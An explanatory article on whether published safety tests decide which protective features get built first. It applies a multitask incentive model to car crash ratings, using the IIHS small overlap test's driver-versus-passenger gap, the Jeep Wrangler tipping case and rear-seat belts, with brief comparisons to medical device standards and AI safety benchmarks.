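# Do Standardized Safety Tests Decide Which Protective Features Get Built First?

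## How a published test could change what developers build first

A standardized safety test measures how well a product protects people, under conditions that the testing body publishes in advance. The test protocol specifies the set-up, the measurements and the scoring. For a crash test, that includes the speed of the car, the barrier it hits, the dummies inside and the injury readings that count. Developers therefore know which dangers will be scored before they design the product. Cars, medical devices and AI systems all face such tests. Rising test scores do not show whether the tests cause engineers to address the measured dangers first and leave the unmeasured ones for later, or perhaps never address them.

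### Buyers, regulators and release decisions

Car ratings put pressure on manufacturers through buyers. The oldest rating programme (a body that tests products and publishes comparative scores) is the American New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, runs it under a 1972 law that called for comparative crash information for consumers. The first crash tests took place in 1978, on cars of model year 1979. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), NCAP's frontal test was the legally required test run at 35 mph instead of 30. NHTSA sets no minimum score, so no car can fail. It publishes the results, which it has given as one to five stars since the 1990s.

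That pressure built slowly. Carmakers at first believed that "safety does not sell", and more than 15 years passed before they competed for ratings, according to MarkLines' *NCAP (New Car Assessment Program) Overview and Trends*, a trade summary. By 2005 they were telling GAO that test results had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five-star ratings. A rating influences carmakers only to the extent that buyers care about it, so the same protocol may have had almost no influence in 1982 and a great deal in 2002.

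Two other rating programmes matter as much as NHTSA's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that insurers founded in 1959, has rated cars in crash tests since 1995. IIHS writes in *Who we are* that manufacturers design vehicles with its tests in mind because they know that buyers consult the ratings. Euro NCAP, the European programme, has governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies as its members. It describes its newer truck ratings as a way to create "a market for safety" beyond what regulation requires. All of these programmes combine many measurements into a headline score, the stars or award that a buyer sees.

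Medical device makers face a different kind of pressure, which comes from market approval. A consensus standard is a technical standard, written by a committee, that regulators accept as evidence that a device is safe in the respects it covers. Many come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body whose national members nominate experts to draft standards in technical committees. Manufacturers may take part alongside regulators and consumer groups. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale. According to FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, a manufacturer can satisfy part of a review requirement by sending the agency a "declaration of conformity" to a recognised standard. The declaration may also reduce the supporting information that a submission needs, according to FDA training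 material.

Conforming to a standard is voluntary, and FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) is itself labeled "nonbinding". But a manufacturer that skips the standard has to convince the reviewer some other way, at its own expense. Meeting the standard simplifies the review, but exceeding it, even by a wide margin, doesn't simplify the review further.

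AI evaluations influence developers through reputation and release decisions. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that developers and outside researchers use to measure a model's unsafe behaviour. Once the scores are public, customers, journalists and governments can compare developers. Other evaluations inform release decisions. A developer may commit in advance to hold a model back, or to add safeguards such as a filter on dangerous requests, if a result crosses a threshold. For these evaluations, the developer often picks the test, sometimes writes it, and in many cases also decides what follows from the result, whereas a carmaker has no such control over its safety star rating.

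A test can also lose influence over time as more vehicles do well on it. In 1995, about half of the vehicles IIHS rated in its original test came out marginal or poor. Since model year 2013, virtually all have earned the top rating in that test, and IIHS has kept introducing harder tests to give makers a reason to improve. NHTSA was slower to do this. More than 95 percent of its 49 frontal and 18 side crash tests in 2004 ended in four or five stars, and GAO concluded that the programme gave makers little reason to improve further. A test that nearly every vehicle does well on may still discourage makers from reducing protection, but it can hardly explain why they develop new features.

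### Inventing a feature, fitting it sooner, or shaping it

People who say a test "drove" a safety feature may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The strongest claim is that the test caused someone to invent the feature. This would require that nobody was selling or developing it before the test writers made their plans known. Examples among cars will be scarce, partly because of how the programmes work. Before NHTSA updates NCAP, it requires a significant safety need, existing vehicle designs, the potential to improve safety, and an objective test procedure. Requiring existing designs nearly rules out invention. Euro NCAP's early pole test, in which a car slides sideways into a narrow post, also depended on the feature already existing. GAO reported in 2005 that Euro NCAP and its Australian counterpart made the test optional, at the maker's expense, and offered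 it only for cars that already had head-protecting side airbags.

A more modest claim is that the test caused makers to fit an existing feature sooner, or on more cars. European and Australian officials told GAO that they award points for equipment such as seat belt reminders to encourage this. IIHS makes a similar claim about automatic emergency braking, which was just starting to spread when the institute began to rate it in 2013, but says only that its ratings "helped speed its adoption". The claim is plausible but rather hard to check. The usual measure is fitment, the share of products sold that carry the feature as standard. Fitment of a useful feature tends to rise anyway, so measuring the test's effect requires an estimate of what fitment would have been without the test.

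A test may also shape the details of a feature. When IIHS designed its side-impact test in 2003, it chose a dummy about 5 feet tall and 110 pounds, partly in the hope that makers would fit curtain airbags that reach low enough to protect short passengers. Curtain airbags already existed, but the test could influence how far down they hung. Makers can also tune such details to the exact test conditions, which is legitimate design work, not cheating. Tuning may do no harm, or it may leave protection weak at a slightly different angle, speed or body size. The same test can therefore bring a feature forward by several years and make its design slightly worse for real crashes.

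### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a well-known economics paper, considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure, and therefore reward, only some of them. Its opening example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to give up curiosity, creative thinking and writing for the narrow skills on the exam. The critics' case depends on teaching involving several tasks, because pay can then change how teachers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

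If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured task harder for a teacher, the two are substitutes, and a bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the other. If it makes the unmeasured task easier, they are complements, and the bonus increases effort on both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume, in a footnote, that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without any financial reward for it. This assumption matters because without that voluntary effort, there would be no teaching of higher-order thinking for the bonus to reduce.

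The same reasoning fits a developer who divides effort between a tested safety property and an untested one, meaning an aspect of safety that no protocol in force measures. Let *t* be effort on the tested property and *u* effort on the untested one. Each unit of either brings the developer *m*, which stands for every ordinary motive: law, liability, buyers' wishes, conscience. The test adds a further reward *s* for each unit of *t* and nothing for *u*. The developer's gain and cost are then:

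gain = (m + s)t + mu

cost = (t² + u²)/2 + ktu

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort costlier than the last. The number *k* sets how the two kinds of work affect each other's cost. It is positive for substitutes, zero for unrelated tasks and negative for complements, and has to lie between −1 and 1 for the example to behave. The developer adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings:

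t + ku = m + s

u + kt = m

Solving the pair gives t = (m + s − km)/(1 − k²) and u = (m − k(m + s))/(1 − k²), as long as neither comes out below zero. With m = 1, compare no test (s = 0) with a test whose reward equals the ordinary motive (s = 1):

| k | t, no test | t, with test | u, no test | u, with test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
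| −0.5 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

At k = 0.5, the test reduces work on the untested property to zero. This is crowding out, where a test draws effort away from untested work. At k = −0.5, the test increases untested work by a third, which is spillover. The tested property improves in every row, so we can't tell from an industry's rising scores which row it is in.

Crowding out does not necessarily make people less safe. At k = 0.5, total effort still rises from 1.33 to 2. If the two properties protect people separately and equally well, the test does good on balance. If protection needs both, so that its value is *t* times *u*, the value drops from 0.44 to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze an extreme case of this second kind, in which a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a job done without care is worthless. They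 prove that when the contractor can shift attention freely between speed and care, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for speed. Applied to product safety, this result would be an argument against having the test.

Few products are that extreme, because developers usually have strong reasons besides the test to do safety work. If *m* rises from 1 to 2 and *k* stays at 0.5, the same test cuts *u* from 1.33 to 0.67 instead of to zero. Liability law and demanding customers therefore protect untested properties both by motivating the work directly and by keeping the test from dominating the developer's budget.

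The model describes amounts of effort, not dates, but it still implies an order. Before any work has begun, the next unit of *t* brings m + s and the next unit of *u* brings only m, whatever the value of *k*, so a developer short of time will start with the tested property in all three rows. A test can therefore change what gets built first without any crowding out, whether or not the untested work follows later.

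### What *k* looks like in a product

Positive *k* comes most often from the two properties competing for the same engineers, the same months before launch, and the same few kilograms or centimetres of space. It can also come from physics. Some experts told GAO that makers had stiffened the fronts of large vehicles to score well in crash tests, since a heavier vehicle has more energy to absorb, and a stiff, heavy front is more dangerous to the small car it hits. Once a pickup has that structure, it is harder to reduce the damage it does to other cars.

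*k* is near zero when different teams with different budgets do the two jobs, as may be true of a car's headlights and its head restraints. It is negative when one part serves both purposes. Makers fit curtain airbags mainly for side impacts, but the curtains cover the windows, so they may also keep unbelted occupants from being thrown out in a rollover. In 2005 NHTSA was looking into that use, while its rollover rating measured only how likely a vehicle was to tip over, not what happened to the people inside. If the curtains do work in rollovers, a maker that bought them for a side test had already paid for much of the rollover protection. The equivalent in AI would be if training a model against one family of dangerous requests also made it safer on related ones. The benchmark for the first family wouldn't show this, so someone would have to test the related requests separately.

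The value of *k* probably also depends on how much notice developers get. At the start of a new design, engineers can look for one structure that serves both purposes. Close to launch, the structure is fixed and every hour of work could be spent on something else. Some carmakers complained to GAO that the European and Australian programmes had given them only six months' notice of changes. The model would predict crowding out when notice is that short.

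Nursing homes provide evidence that the mechanism operates in practice. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) studied a policy that published nursing homes' results on some measures of quality but not others. Scores improved on the reported measures and got worse on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut quality inputs, and consumers started to respond to the published scores. It looks as if the homes shifted a fixed amount of effort toward the reported measures. But this is one policy in one industry, where the same staff plausibly handle both the reported and unreported aspects of care, so a positive *k* is not very surprising. An engineering firm with separate departments could behave quite differently.

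### Comparisons that can isolate a test's effect

The most convincing comparison is between tested and untested parts of the same product. If a crash test strikes only the driver's side, for example, researchers can compare that side with the passenger's side of the same car. Both sides have the same manufacturer, price, buyers and laws, which rules out most other explanations for a difference in protection.

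Even this comparison is accurate only if the test leaves the untested part unchanged, which is uncertain. In the worked example, the test raises *t* by 1.33 at both k = 0.5 (crowding out) and k = −0.5 (spillover). But the gap it opens between *t* and *u* is 2 with crowding out and 0.67 with spillover. An observer who took the gap for the effect on *t* would overstate it by half in the first case and understate it by half in the second.

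Comparing products from before and after a test's announcement also helps. The comparison should use the announcement date because developers react when they learn of a protocol, which may be years before the first official result. For NCAP, NHTSA publishes a request for comments in the Federal Register and later a final decision that includes the lead time, so the dates are on record. IIHS can change a test by internal decision, so it is harder to determine when manufacturers first learned of the change. The announcement must also come early enough to influence the design, because a new body structure that appears a few months after a surprise announcement was almost certainly already planned.

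A third comparison is between markets with a test and markets without one. Countries differ in income, law and roads, so a difference in equipment between two of them proves little about the test's effect. The evidence is much stronger if a maker sells the same model in both kinds of market, leaves a feature off where no programme tests for it, and adds it there once a programme starts.

Smaller signs can back these up. Some headline scores, including some of Euro NCAP's stars, depend on a threshold. Results that bunch just above it suggest that developers aimed at it, since the physical danger does not change abruptly at that point. Statements by engineers and companies are also evidence of motive, though not always reliable. Field data, such as crash statistics, implant registries and user reports, are needed to show whether the improvement helped anyone, but on their own they cannot show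 why the developer made it.

A vehicle can score well under one protocol and still protect people poorly in a closely related crash. GAO found 27 vehicles to which IIHS had given its lowest rating for side impacts, mainly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA, which used a lower barrier and left head injuries out of its side stars, had given 21 of them four or five stars. This does not show that NHTSA's test drew work away from protecting heads, because those vehicles might have lacked side airbags even if NHTSA had never tested anything. The test crowded out head protection only if developers did less of that work than they would have done without it.

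### Rival explanations

Legal requirements are the most obvious alternative explanation for safety improvements credited to published tests. GAO credited NCAP with helping to make cars safer and pointed to the rise in average ratings, which by 2004 had reached about 4.6 stars for drivers in frontal tests. In the same decades, the United States enacted an airbag requirement after long lobbying by IIHS and others. The effects of laws and ratings can become impossible to separate. NHTSA was due to raise the legal frontal test to 35 mph for vehicles built after September 2007, after which the law and the rating would use the same crash at the same speed.

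Industry agreements also make the effect of safety tests harder to isolate. Two years after IIHS began rating automatic braking, ten carmakers promised the institute and NHTSA that they would make it standard on all new vehicles, and the signatories eventually covered more than 99 percent of the US market. The ratings may have made that promise easier to give, but fitment figures from after 2015 don't show how much.

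Other changes happen without anyone organising them. Sensors get cheaper, buyers who once ignored safety start to ask about it, a lawsuit makes one kind of injury expensive, or a developer's own engineers conclude that a danger is serious and deal with it. In the worked example, all of these raise *m*, which can improve the tested property even without a test.

The most awkward rival explanation is that test writers often choose features that already exist and look promising. NHTSA's prerequisites make this a matter of policy. Carmakers told GAO that competition might bring crash-avoidance technology to market before NHTSA could decide to include it and work out how to test it. When that happens, the spread of the feature partly causes the creation of the test, and fitment will rise after the test begins even if the test has no effect. The same problem may arise with a consensus standard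 when manufacturers sit on the committee, and with a benchmark when the developer selects it.

If the test mattered, the feature should have spread faster after the announcement than before. The change should be largest among companies that had been slow to adopt it, since the leaders were going to fit it anyway. A feature of about the same age and price that no programme rated should have spread more slowly.

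## The small overlap crash test and the side of the car it hit

From 2012 to 2017, IIHS rated vehicles on a severe frontal crash on the driver's side but did not rate the same crash on the passenger's side. Researchers could therefore compare the tested and untested sides of the same car.

### How the test works

IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012) describes the test. A propulsion system brings the car to 40 mph and releases it 25 centimetres before a rigid steel barrier. The barrier overlaps only the outer 25 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and the front passenger seat is empty. Technicians record the positions of 18 points on the driver's side, such as the brake pedal and the footrest, before and after the crash. The difference is the intrusion, or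 how far the crash pushed the structure into the space where a person sits. The protocol lets technicians disconnect the front passenger's airbags if they would block a camera.

IIHS then rates the vehicle good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on the intrusion, the injury readings from the dummy, and how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement.

A car's main protective structures in a frontal crash include two long rails that run from front to back, one on each side. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) defines small overlap crashes as those in which the force lands outside these rails. The barrier covers the car's full width in the government's frontal test and 40 percent of it in the older IIHS test, called moderate overlap. A barrier that covers only 25 percent can miss the rail altogether.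 The force then goes through the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between the engine and the cabin), and the cabin must withstand most of it.

IIHS chose this crash because people were still dying in vehicles that did well in the moderate overlap test. Small overlap crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those vehicles.

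The first results came out in August 2012, which is also the date on the protocol. Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012) lists 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned good ratings, the Infiniti G earned an acceptable one, and the other eight, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were rated marginal or poor. All were 2012 models, so their makers had finished designing them before IIHS published the protocol. Liability law, wealthy customers and concern for their reputations already gave these companies reasons to build safe cars, but for most of them those reasons had not been enough to produce good protection in this kind of crash.

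### The response on the driver's side

Carmakers reacted to the test within two years. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) found in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* that 13 carmakers had redesigned models to do better in the test. Every redesign reinforced the cabin. Some also added energy-absorbing structures in the fenders, or parts that engage the barrier and push the car sideways so that it glances off. Among eight models that IIHS tested before and after the changes, intrusion fell by 6 to 45 centimetres.

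Reducing intrusion did not always make the driver safer. A stiffer cabin slows down more abruptly, and when a car glances off the barrier, the dummy moves toward the door. In three of the redesigns, the makers had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough to these changes, and the risk of injury rose.

By June 2016 the same number of manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The test seems to be the only plausible cause, since no law required protection in this crash and only IIHS ran the test. The timing also fits. Mays, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, an article for the car-shopping site Cars.com, pointed out that the Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5, Toyota Camry and Toyota RAV4 all improved through structural changes within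 the same model generation. A manufacturer that reworks the body of a car already on sale, instead of waiting a few years for a full redesign, probably has a pressing reason.

The changes were not free, either. NHTSA estimated that improving a 2014 Chevrolet Silverado pickup for this test would add 9 kilograms.

### Seven small SUVs hit on the other side

IIHS staff noticed that some vehicles had extra front structure only on the driver's side. About a year before the main study, the institute's spokesman, Russ Rader, told Mays that this happened "frequently enough" to justify further tests. Mays asked every major carmaker whether it had made such one-sided changes. Honda said its body structures protected both sides equally. Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world performance, not outside tests. Toyota declined to comment because the information was proprietary.

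Becky Mueller, a senior research engineer at IIHS, then led a study that crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side at 40 mph. All seven had good driver-side ratings. IIHS published the passenger-side results as provisional ratings, along with what its engineers saw when they removed the bumper covers:

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Sides look alike? | Extra intrusion on passenger's side |
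| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes | Slight |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes | Almost none |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes | Slight |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes | Substantial |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No | 10 inches |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes | Substantial |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No | 13 inches |

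In the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely. The RAV4's door came open, which could allow the passenger to be thrown out in a real crash. The Forester and CX-5 are in some ways more worrying, because the difference between their two sides wasn't visible. A maker can strengthen a cabin with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, and IIHS thought Subaru and Mazda had probably done this only on the driver's side.

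The finding that only one of seven vehicles earned a good rating somewhat overstates the problem. Mueller picked vehicles that already had the top rating on the driver's side, so the passenger's side could only match that rating or fall below it. The Encore lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags, though the car's structure performed almost identically on both sides. Intrusion is a better guide than the ratings, and it was much worse on the passenger's side in four of the seven vehicles. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, the conference paper on the same tests, also named higher intrusion as the main reason for the gap between driver and passenger protection.

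The driver's side of the Toyota RAV4 was rated poor in 2013 and good by 2015, but Toyota had not made the same improvements on the passenger's side, according to *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*, a news story from June 2016. The passenger's side of the 2015 model was rated poor, as the driver's side had been before Toyota improved it. The test seems to have led Toyota to improve the driver's side and leave the passenger's side about as it was. However, the four rating categories are broad, and IIHS had no passenger-side result for the 2013 model to compare.

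### The crash that other countries test

Mueller's team also ran two moderate overlap crashes on the passenger's side, as a spot check. They used the CR-V, whose two sides looked alike, and the RAV4, which had visible differences between its sides. Both vehicles performed about as well as they had on the driver's side, and both would have earned good ratings.

Mueller's explanation was that carmakers sell many of these models worldwide. In countries where people drive on the left, the driver sits on the right, so a driver-side moderate overlap test there hits the side where an American passenger sits. Together, the American and foreign tests cover both sides of the car. The small overlap test had no foreign equivalent, so carmakers lacked the "same incentive for symmetrical design".

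The spot check makes it hard to argue that Toyota simply cared less about passengers, since the same RAV4 protected its passenger well in the type of crash that programmes abroad did cover. But the check included only two vehicles, and the two types of crash differ in more than who tests them. A moderate overlap crash loads the main front structure, which a maker would probably build much the same on both sides regardless of testing. Makers had also had about 20 years to adapt to the moderate overlap test. The result is what one would expect if makers design for the tests, but the spot check is a weaker control than it first appears.

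### Reasons a maker might have for a weaker right side

Some difference between left and right is natural. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the sloping floor panel in front of the driver's feet, and the passenger's side has no such bracing. In the CR-V and the Tucson, intrusion on the passenger's side was highest at that panel. Measurements also vary between crashes of the same model, and IIHS accepted that this could account for the small differences in these two vehicles. Neither explanation comes close to accounting for an extra 10 or 13 inches of intrusion.

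David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, said the institute had also encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that meant they could improve more vehicles quickly. Many vehicles on the road carry a driver but no front passenger. Toyota likewise said in Meier's *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (2016) that it had taken "immediate steps" on the driver's side instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both.

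This defence is reasonable, and it concedes that the test set the order of work. The poor results of 2012 suggest that most makers had been doing little to protect anyone in this crash. The test therefore seems to have put passengers behind drivers without displacing protection that makers would otherwise have given them. The order still mattered to passengers, more than 1,600 of whom died in the right-front seat in frontal crashes of all kinds in 2014.

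How soon the passenger side improved depended on when the maker next redesigned the vehicle. The previous Hyundai Tucson had a poor driver-side rating, but the version redesigned for 2016 was good on both sides, even though IIHS had not yet rated any vehicle's passenger side. Toyota said it was improving both sides on its new platform, beginning with the 2016 Prius. Makers making late fixes to an existing body strengthened it where the barrier would hit, while engineers designing a new one could improve the whole car. This matches the earlier suggestion that crowding out is most likely when makers have little notice and spillover is most likely when they have plenty.

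### After the passenger's side counted

IIHS launched a passenger-side rating in October 2017. The crash is a mirror image of the original, with a second dummy in the passenger's seat. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (IIHS, 2017) says the institute developed the test after finding that some manufacturers were "giving short shrift to the right side".

All 13 cars in the first group had good driver-side ratings. On the passenger's side, ten were rated good, one was acceptable, and the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat were marginal because the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. None had a marginal or poor structure, but differences between the two sides remained. In the Mazda 6, intrusion reached 9 inches on the passenger's side and 5 inches on the driver's.

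Mueller thought some makers had reacted to the 2016 study, in which IIHS said it might start rating the passenger's side. She pointed to improved passenger airbags, which makers can probably change faster than a body structure. This is plausible, but these were newer models and midsize cars, while the 2016 study tested small SUVs. NHTSA was also considering an angled frontal test for its own ratings, and Saunders, Parent and Ames describe research crashes for it on both the left and right sides in *NHTSA Oblique Crash Test Results*. Mueller said the new airbags seemed to suit both tests, so the improvement can't be credited to IIHS alone.

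For its 2018 awards, IIHS began requiring an acceptable or good passenger-side rating for Top Safety Pick+, its highest award. For 2019, it required a good rating for that award and at least an acceptable one for the lower award, Top Safety Pick. According to IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018), the passenger-side rating alone kept four vehicles, including the Honda Pilot, from the top award that year. Five more fell short on both passenger protection and headlights.

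Pickups lagged in passenger-side protection. Automotive Fleet's *Pickup Trucks Need to Improve Passenger-Side Protection* (2019) reports passenger-side ratings for 11 crew cab models. The Ford F-150, Nissan Titan and Ram 1500 were rated good, the Honda Ridgeline and Toyota Tacoma acceptable, five others marginal and the Toyota Tundra poor. Most pickups had good driver-side ratings by then. Pickups face a harder test because a heavier vehicle brings more energy to a fixed barrier, but that applies equally to both sides. Seven years after the driver-side test began, much of this class still had the gap between driver and passenger protection that Mueller had found in small SUVs.

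The gap between the two sides has since mostly closed. When the driver's side test started, about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one. By March 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). IIHS merged the two sides into a single rating in 2024, according to a review of its crash tests (IIHS, 2026). Both of its awards now require a good rating. The winners that IIHS (2026) announced in March include the Forester, which was rated marginal on the passenger's side in 2016, and the crew cab Tundra, which was rated poor in 2019.

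### The Jeep that tipped over

The Jeep Wrangler had a different problem, which the standard measurements did not cover. Jeep redesigned the vehicle in 2018. Because the previous generation had a good driver-side rating, IIHS let the company submit video and data from its own crash test in place of an IIHS test. The Wrangler stayed upright in that test. When IIHS crashed a 2019 model as part of its audits, the vehicle tipped onto its passenger side, and did so again in a retest the company requested.

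IIHS's *Jeep Wrangler tips over in crash test despite modifications* (2022) reports that the vehicle did well on the usual measures, with the cabin holding its shape and the restraints controlling the dummy. IIHS still lowered the rating to marginal because tipping over increases the chance that someone is thrown out, especially from a vehicle with a removable roof, removable doors and no side curtain airbags. The Wrangler would have received a better rating if IIHS had scored only the measures listed in its protocol.

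Stellantis, which makes Jeeps, changed the structure, but the 2022 model also tipped over. With a further change to the frame rail, Wranglers built after October 2025 stay upright and earn an acceptable rating, according to IIHS's *Jeep Wrangler modifications solve crash-test tipping issue* (2026). In the passenger-side test, the dummy's readings still showed a high risk of injury to the right foot and leg. There is no evidence that Jeep caused the tipping by designing for the test. But Stellantis twice tried to fix a danger that it might have left alone if the institute had not marked the vehicle down for it.

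### Deaths on the road

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11 percent for vehicles rated acceptable and 5 percent for those rated marginal, though the 5 percent reduction was not statistically significant.

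Federal crash records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the study covers all types of frontal crashes. The benefit is probably larger in the crashes that the test imitates. But vehicles with good ratings may also be safer for reasons that the adjustments don't capture, such as newer belts and airbags. Teoh and Monfort conclude that the rating "encourages" safer designs, but the evidence for that comes from the redesigns, not from death rates. The study also leaves out passengers.

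The only estimate for passengers is rough. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) calculated how many more people would have died by the end of 2024 if the share of good-rated vehicles had stayed where it was when each test began. They credit the driver-side test with saving about 3,600 lives and the passenger-side test with saving 185. They assume carmakers would have made no progress without the tests, an assumption that favors IIHS, which employs all three authors.

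The passenger-side figure is small partly because that test is newer and the seat is often empty. Another reason is that a good rating reduced the death rate for people wearing seat belts by an estimated 3 percent, compared with 20 percent for the driver-side test. Schumacher and colleagues counted deaths among front-row occupants for all the frontal tests. If they included drivers in the passenger-side analysis, their estimate would understate any benefit to passengers. Nobody has published a dedicated study of whether the passenger-side rating saves lives.

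## Rear seats and bodies unlike the standard crash dummy

A crash test can leave people out because of where they sit or how their bodies differ from the dummy's. Protection for front passengers fell behind protection for drivers in the small overlap crash while IIHS tested with only a driver dummy. The institute's oldest crash test had no dummy in the back seat for 27 years. The standard dummy is also modeled on an average man.

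### Front belts and rear belts

IIHS introduced its oldest test, moderate overlap, in 1995. In this test, described in IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022), a vehicle travelling at 40 mph strikes a barrier with 40 percent of its width, on the driver's side. The barrier's aluminium honeycomb face crushes, so the forces resemble those between two vehicles of equal weight that meet at just under 40 mph each. Until 2022, the test's only dummy was the size of an average man and sat in the driver's seat.

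Over those years, carmakers added airbags and better seat belts to the front seats. The two belt devices that matter most here are the crash tensioner and the force limiter. The tensioner pulls the belt tight the instant a crash begins, so the person starts slowing down with the car. The limiter then lets out a little webbing before the belt presses too hard on the chest. It can be as simple as a small metal rod in the belt's reel that twists under load. The limiter lets the body move forward, which is much less dangerous if the tensioner has already removed the slack.

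In *Rear-seat occupant protection hasn't kept pace with the front* (2019), IIHS president David Harkey called the institute's frontal tests "a big reason why" carmakers had worked so hard on the front seats. Carmakers had other reasons to start there. Only 12.3 percent of occupants in the crashes studied in *Rear seat safety* (Durbin, Jermakian and colleagues, 2015) were in the rear row, so the same money probably protected more people in front. The federal airbag requirement also covers only the front seats. A front airbag makes a force limiter easier to use because it catches the head, whereas a rear passenger whose belt gives too much may hit the seat in front.

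These reasons better explain why automakers started with the front seats than why the rear seats took so long. In late 2022, fewer than half of new vehicles had advanced belts in the back, although automakers had used them in front seats for years.

By then the risks in the two rows had diverged. In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, belted rear occupants were 46 percent more likely to die in a crash than belted front passengers, after adjusting for age and sex. Durbin and colleagues calculated this by combining federal records of deaths with estimates of how many people were in crashes from 2007 to 2012.

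Across all the vehicles studied, which went back to model year 2000, the risk in the back seat relative to the front depended heavily on age. Children up to 3 had about a quarter as much risk in the back as in the front, while children aged 9 to 12 had 1.83 times as much. There was no evidence of a difference between front and back for people aged 13 to 54. For people 55 and over, the estimate was 1.41 times the risk in the back, but it was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

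The 46 percent figure is weaker evidence about frontal tests than it looks because it covers crashes from every direction. Durbin and colleagues single out two directions as significantly worse for rear occupants, the rear and the right side. In a separate analysis of belted occupants of the same age and sex, NHTSA found that the rear seats of cars had no statistically significant advantage over the front. That would mean the rear seats had lost their earlier advantage without clearly becoming less safe than the front.

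IIHS (2024) attributes the back seat's decline in safety relative to the front entirely to the front becoming safer. Durbin and colleagues' figures support this, even though a stiffened cabin stops abruptly, which is hard on anyone whose belt has no load limiter. Among belted rear occupants, the risk of serious injury was lowest, at 0.3 percent, in vehicles from model year 2007 onward. The frontal tests therefore don't seem to have left rear passengers worse off than before, but they may have delayed improvements in the back seat, which the injury rates can't show.

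Better belts would probably have saved some of the people who died. IIHS researchers examined 117 frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured belted rear passengers aged 6 or older. Chest injuries were the most common, affecting 22 of the survivors and 17 of the 37 people whose fatal injuries were on record. Most of these injuries came from the force of the shoulder belt. Most of the people who died still had enough space around them to survive.

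### Fifteen small SUVs with a dummy in the back

In December 2022, IIHS published the first results of an updated moderate overlap test. The institute added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. The speed, barrier and driver dummy stayed the same.

All 15 small SUVs in the first group earned good ratings in the original test, but only the Ford Escape and Volvo XC40 earned them in the new test. The Toyota RAV4 was rated acceptable, three others marginal and nine poor. In the nine rated poor, the rear dummy's readings indicated high risks of head, neck and chest injury. The driver dummy's readings indicated minimal risk in every vehicle, apart from a slightly elevated risk to the right foot in the Chevrolet Equinox. Most midsize SUVs also fell short, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023).

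The comparison between front and back seats is rougher than the one between the two sides of the RAV4 in the small overlap crash, because the seats also differ in who uses them, what the law requires and how much space there is for equipment.

Having the equipment was not always enough. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Most small SUVs flunk updated insurance industry crash tests*, Harkey said some of the SUVs already had more sophisticated rear belts, but their makers needed to check whether the belts were firing at the right time. Counting the vehicles fitted with these belts would have classed those SUVs as protected. Getting the timing right takes crash tests with a dummy in the back seat, and until then no American rating programme had run a frontal test like that.

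Automakers had notice since at least April 2019, when IIHS said it was developing a rear-seat test, yet 13 of the 15 SUVs fell short of a good rating. Some of these designs were probably too far along to change, and engineers have little to design for until the criteria are published. Ford adjusted the Escape's rear belts in time, and the good rating applied only to vehicles built after May 2022, when it made that change.

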